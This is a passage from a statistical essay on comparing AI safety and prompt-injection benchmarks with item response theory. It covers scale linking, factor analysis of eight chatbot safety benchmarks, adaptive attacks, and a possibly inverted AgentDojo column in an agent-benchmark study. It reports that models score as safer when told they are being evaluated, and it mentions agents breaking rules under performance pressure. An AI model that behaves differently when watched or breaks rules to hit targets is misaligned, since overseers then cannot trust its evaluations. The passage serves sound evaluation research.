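Here θ is the model's resistance. The case's difficulty, b, is the resistance at which a model has a 50% chance of resisting the attack. The case's discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance changes with θ near b. A model one unit above a case's difficulty resists 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. A case that every model resists provides no information about how the models differ.

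The formula can compare two models tested on different cases, as long as all the cases have positions on the same scale. Because a is positive, it also makes the strong assumption that the more resistant of two models has the better chance on every case.

Real results often break this rule. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers overall. On one set of 250 questions, however, one version led by about 30 percentage points when the correct answer was option A, and the other led by about 35 points when it was option C. Attacks can produce the same pattern. In Sakib and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-4.1 when the injection was in a tool's output but less safe when it was in the tool's description.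 A single value of θ per model cannot reproduce both results.

### Linking two scales

The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 3 to every θ and every b changes none of the probabilities, and neither does doubling them all while halving every a. Two teams that fit the model separately therefore get scales that differ like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the conversion has the same form:

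resistance on A's scale = k × (resistance on B's scale) + c.

Linking means finding k and c. Common-item linking compares the two difficulty estimates for each case that appears in both tests. Common-person linking compares the two resistance estimates for each test-taker (here, a model) that took both tests, so it needs no shared cases.

In the following invented example, three models took both benchmarks and a fourth, S, took only benchmark B.

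| Model | Resistance on A's scale | Resistance on B's scale |
|---|---|---|
| P | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| R | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| S | not tested | 0.4 |

Mean–sigma linking, a simple method, sets k and c so that the shared models have the same average and spread on both scales. Their spread on A is 1.5 times their spread on B, so k = 1.5. Their average is 0.5 on A and 0 on B, so c = 0.5. Model S therefore has a resistance of 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1 on A's scale. If one of A's cases has a difficulty of 0.6 and a discrimination of 2, S should resist it 73% of the time, which is an attack success rate (ASR) of 27%. Repeating this for every case in A and averaging the results would predict S's ASR on A, even though S was not run on it.

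The prediction is reliable only if the anchors (the models or cases that connect the two tests) behave alike in both. Suppose R's developer had trained it on B's cases, which raised its resistance there from 1.0 to 3.0. Then k falls to about 0.72 and c to about 0.02, and S's position on A's scale drops from 1.1 to about 0.31. The predicted ASR on the same case rises from 27% to 64%, although S has not changed. With only two shared models, nobody could notice the problem, because a straight line always fits two points.

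Testing companies have methods for finding bad anchors. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, link successive versions of the Duolingo English Test through shared questions. They fit a provisional link, drop the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and repeat this up to five times. They argue that the anchors need to be stable only as a group, so a minority of questions can become easier or harder without ruining the link. But each of their calibrations covers tens of thousands of questions. A team with eight shared models can't discard many, and one bad anchor is an eighth of the total.

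A shared model's results can also change over time and with the system prompt. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared hosted models' answers with their earlier ones. After two months, one model's result had changed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness test, when ordinary variation would have produced 2.0%. The study also gave models a system prompt saying that this was an evaluation and that they should be as cautious as possible. The typical increase in estimated ability was 1.69 units, on a scale where the standard deviation between models is about 1. A model run on two agent benchmarks might therefore not serve as an anchor between them if their system prompts differ.

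Linking also needs many test-takers, because the item parameters are estimates. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had more than 3,000 language models, all of which had answered every question. They split each benchmark into blocks of at least 100 questions, fitted a version of the statistical model to each block, and used the shared language models to put the blocks on one scale. They report that the statistical model from an earlier project, which estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 language models, fits its data very badly.

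There is much less data on attacks. Stanford's AIMS Lab has assembled item-level results for the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. They cover 29 systems and 1,081 items, but 26% of the system-item pairs are missing. Five of the 29 systems use the same version of GPT-4o, four of them with an added defence, so fewer than 29 of the systems are independent.

Even a perfect link between the benchmarks' scales would only partly answer how the attacks compare. Suppose attack B's cases are harder to resist, on the linked scale, than attack A's. Attack B may be stronger, or its benchmark may have goals that agents find easier to carry out. Running the same models on both benchmarks isn't enough to separate these explanations. The benchmarks also need to share a baseline attack, a group of cases, or something similar.

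### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

The linking formula also assumes that both tests measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption for chatbots by running 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Each model answered each item once at temperature zero, and each benchmark's own judge scored the answers.

They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every model up to eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every item, to look for a few hidden quantities that could produce the correlations between those estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. This is strong evidence against one general "safety" score, because a single number per model would leave more than half of the variance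 unexplained.

They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The table shows which benchmarks belong to each factor and which judge each benchmark uses.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | refusal strictness |
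| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | refusal strictness, reversed |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | handling harm that depends on context | string matching | contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
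| TruthfulQA | giving truthful answers | text-similarity model | truthfulness |

Five of the benchmarks are labeled as testing refusal of harmful requests, yet they fall under three different factors. Results on AdvBench, a common source of test requests in jailbreak research, group with those on a benchmark of health questions rather than with those on HarmBench. A shared label is a poor guide to overlap here, as it was when mapping the goals of agent benchmarks.

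However, the names of the factors may be misleading. The four benchmarks under refusal strictness are the only ones that use a language model as judge. Both benchmarks under contextual harm use string matching, and both under truthfulness use another kind of trained scorer. The factors could therefore partly reflect how the judges work instead of what the models do. Nguyen and colleagues' results from three judges suggest some caution about this explanation, since changing the judge reordered the models much less than it reordered the attacks. Scoring the saved AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge would test the explanation directly, by showing whether AdvBench then falls in HarmBench's group.

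Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of a pattern, not as validated concepts. They are less sure of the third factor than of the second, because one of their checks on individual items favoured two factors. The models also aren't independent, as 36 of the 192 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are the closest pair of benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.89 between their ability estimates. If the abilities are normally distributed, two models picked at random will rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 85% of the time. For AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose correlation is 0.58, the figure is about 70%, and for unrelated benchmarks it would be 50%. A team with HarmBench results can therefore guess fairly well which of two models would do better on SORRY-Bench.

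The correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench gives only a rough prediction of a single model's score. A model one standard deviation above the average on HarmBench should be about 0.89 above it on SORRY-Bench, but the 95% range runs from roughly average to 1.8 standard deviations above. The correlation also does not show whether the two benchmarks' attack success rates are equal. If every model's rate were exactly 30 points higher on SORRY-Bench than on HarmBench, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated.

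Two benchmarks can also rank models the same way but rank attacks differently. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could rank 134 models identically even if a new jailbreak beat an old one on HarmBench and lost to it on SORRY-Bench. The study did not compare attack methods, since it used fixed prompts with a single response to each.

Benchmarks that agree can look unrelated when one is scored in the opposite direction from the others. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering and HarmBench rewards refusing, so a stricter model tends to score higher on HarmBench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined the raw scores from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between the three was −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised it to 0.78.

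### One scale for capability

Researchers have attempted more ambitious comparisons with capability benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses existing results from many benchmarks to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. It treats a whole benchmark roughly as the item response model treats a single case. Models with results on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so researchers can use the scale to compare an old model and a new one that were never tested on the same benchmark.

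Capability estimated in this way has risen linearly over time, even though the method doesn't use dates or computing power. This is some evidence that the scale measures something real, since combining benchmarks arbitrarily would be unlikely to produce such a regular trend. The trend does not show that one number captures everything a model can do.

The same method is less promising for attack benchmarks. The factor analysis found no single dimension of safety even among chatbots that received fixed requests, so benchmarks at different points in a linked chain could measure different things. Linking two benchmarks also requires models with intermediate scores on both. If every new model resists almost every attack in an old benchmark, the results show only that the new models are more resistant than that benchmark can measure.

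### Attacks that adapt to the model

The item response model was built for exams, where every student gets the same question. A fixed injection template fits this reasonably well, but an adaptive attack produces a different text for each target, so b is no longer the difficulty of any particular text.

One solution is to define an item as a whole procedure, such as fifty tries by a given attacking model, using a given attack, to make the agent delete a project. The item's difficulty is the resistance at which a target has an even chance of surviving all fifty. This is a sensible measure, but it changes with the number of tries allowed. Suppose one target resists each independent try 90% of the time and another 99% of the time. Their chances of resisting ten tries in a row are 35% and 90%. In log-odds, which the statistical model uses, both values are lower than for a single try, and the gap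 between them grows from 2.4 to 2.9. The same case therefore needs a new difficulty and a new discrimination for each number of tries.

The model assumes that results on different cases are independent once θ is known. An attacker that stores successful strategies, like the one Kurakin and colleagues tested, violates this assumption, and the difficulty of a case then depends on the order in which the cases are run.

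A model can also be a poor anchor if it was used to select the attacks. If a team keeps only the attacks that worked on one model, those cases are especially hard for that model, and using it to link the benchmarks will distort the scale. Models that weren't used to build either benchmark would be safer anchors.

Adaptive attacks complicate the statistics, but dropping them would be a mistake. NIST concluded from its own experiments on hijacking agents that evaluations need to be adaptive, because red teaming can find new weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks, and that testing over multiple attempts may be more realistic. A workable compromise is to run a small fixed set of attacks on every model as anchors and report the adaptive attacks separately, with their budgets.

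### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agent benchmarks agree. The researchers catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on three of them. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent test injection attacks. They also used published scores from a fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, which measures whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. They report the following rates, where higher is less safe.

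| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
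| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement, they used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the n models, and each model's ranks are added up over the m benchmarks. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then without ties

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Kendall's W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same rank total. Li, Fung and colleagues report W = 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results (p = 0.94). They conclude that the rankings agree no better than random ones, so the choice of benchmark can reverse which model appears safer.

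A W of 0.10 is lower than chance would usually produce. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks, and the p-value means they would give at least 0.10 about 94% of the time. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between the rankings. Four unrelated benchmarks could produce that by chance, but benchmarks that agree could also produce it if one column's scores ran in the opposite direction from the others.

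### A column that may be upside down

The AgentDojo column looks suspicious. It lists an ASR of 100% for GPT-5.4, while Li, Hu and colleagues report at most 1% for the same model on the same benchmark. Sakib and colleagues found 0.0% when the injection was in a tool's output. A different attack or scaffold can change a success rate greatly, but a change from near 0% to 100% would be extraordinary. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent, the other injection benchmark in the table.

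Li, Fung and colleagues ran AgentDojo through Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, and calculated the ASR as "1−security". This is correct if the software records a security score of 1 when the agent avoids the attacker's goal. If it records 1 when the attacker succeeds, the formula gives the share of attacks that failed, and higher values in the ASR column mean that fewer attacks succeeded.

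The documentation for the Inspect version of AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, supports both readings. It defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite. Invariant Labs, a company behind AgentDojo, describes security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal. This makes an inversion more likely but doesn't prove one, because the Inspect version could have changed the convention.

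Older results from the Inspect version support the same conclusion. With its standard attack, GPT-4o had an ASR of 31.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 8.5%. If the printed column is right, all twelve newer models are more vulnerable than GPT-4o was, and the most capable are the most vulnerable. If the column is reversed, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have ASRs near zero, and Grok 4.20 has the highest, at 60%.

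One model, Llama 4 Maverick, fits the printed AgentDojo column better than the reversed one. It had by far the highest ASR on InjecAgent, at 42%, and its printed AgentDojo figure is also high, at 92%. Reversing that figure would give 8%, so the model's ASR would be high on one injection benchmark and low on the other. That difference could be real, because InjecAgent's goals take only one or two steps, while some of AgentDojo's take many, and a weaker agent may fail to finish them.

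A single logged case would show whether the column is inverted. It is inverted if the attacker's money transfer went through and the software recorded a security score of 1. Until someone checks this, the table supports only two conditional results, one if the column is inverted and one if it is not. The values below are W recalculated from the rounded percentages, with averaged ranks and the usual correction for ties.

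| Data | W with the column as printed | W if the column is inverted | Average W for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, 11 models | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Without InjecAgent | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Without InjecAgent and Grok 4.20 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The 0.19 differs from the published 0.10, perhaps because of rounding or a different treatment of ties. The gap between 0.19 and 0.56 matters much more. If the column is inverted, the four rankings agree better than chance would explain (p ≈ 0.01), and the main conclusion of the consistency check no longer holds. Li, Fung and colleagues found their strongest association between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and that rank correlation would change from −0.53 to +0.53. They cited the negative value as a sign that resisting attacks and following rules under pressure are separate qualities.

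Even then, the agreement would depend heavily on Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok and InjecAgent, a W of 0.48 is not clearly better than chance (p ≈ 0.17). Ten models and three benchmarks are too few to distinguish moderate agreement from none.

InjecAgent contributes almost nothing in either case. Ten of the eleven models tied at zero, and Grok came last. Li, Fung and colleagues had already switched to a stronger version of its attack because the basic one gave near-zero rates for most models. The study therefore provides very little evidence on whether two injection benchmarks rank models alike, which is the most important comparison for overlapping attack benchmarks. The remaining two benchmarks test different risks, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on the other.

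### Agreement between AgentDojo's suites

The same study has a more reliable result. Li, Fung and colleagues compared the models' rankings across AgentDojo's Banking, Slack, Travel and Workspace suites and found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.76 and 0.92. Without ties, a τ of 0.76 means that 88% of pairs of models are in the same order in both suites, and a τ of 0.92 means 96%. Inverting the scores in every suite would not change τ, because all the rankings would reverse together.

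For that reason, the agreement cannot show whether the models are vulnerable or resistant. Li, Fung and colleagues cite it as confirmation that the models with an ASR of 100% are truly vulnerable, but models that resisted every attack in every suite would produce equally consistent rankings.

This is good evidence that a ranking of models can carry over from one application to another when the scaffold, the judge and the way of attacking stay the same. The enlarged Workspace suite correlated much less with the others (about 0.38), but only five models completed it, so that figure is mostly noise. Two benchmarks from different teams rarely have the same scaffold, judge and way of attacking. Even within AgentDojo, Sakib and colleagues found that the models they tested ranked differently when only the place of injection changed.
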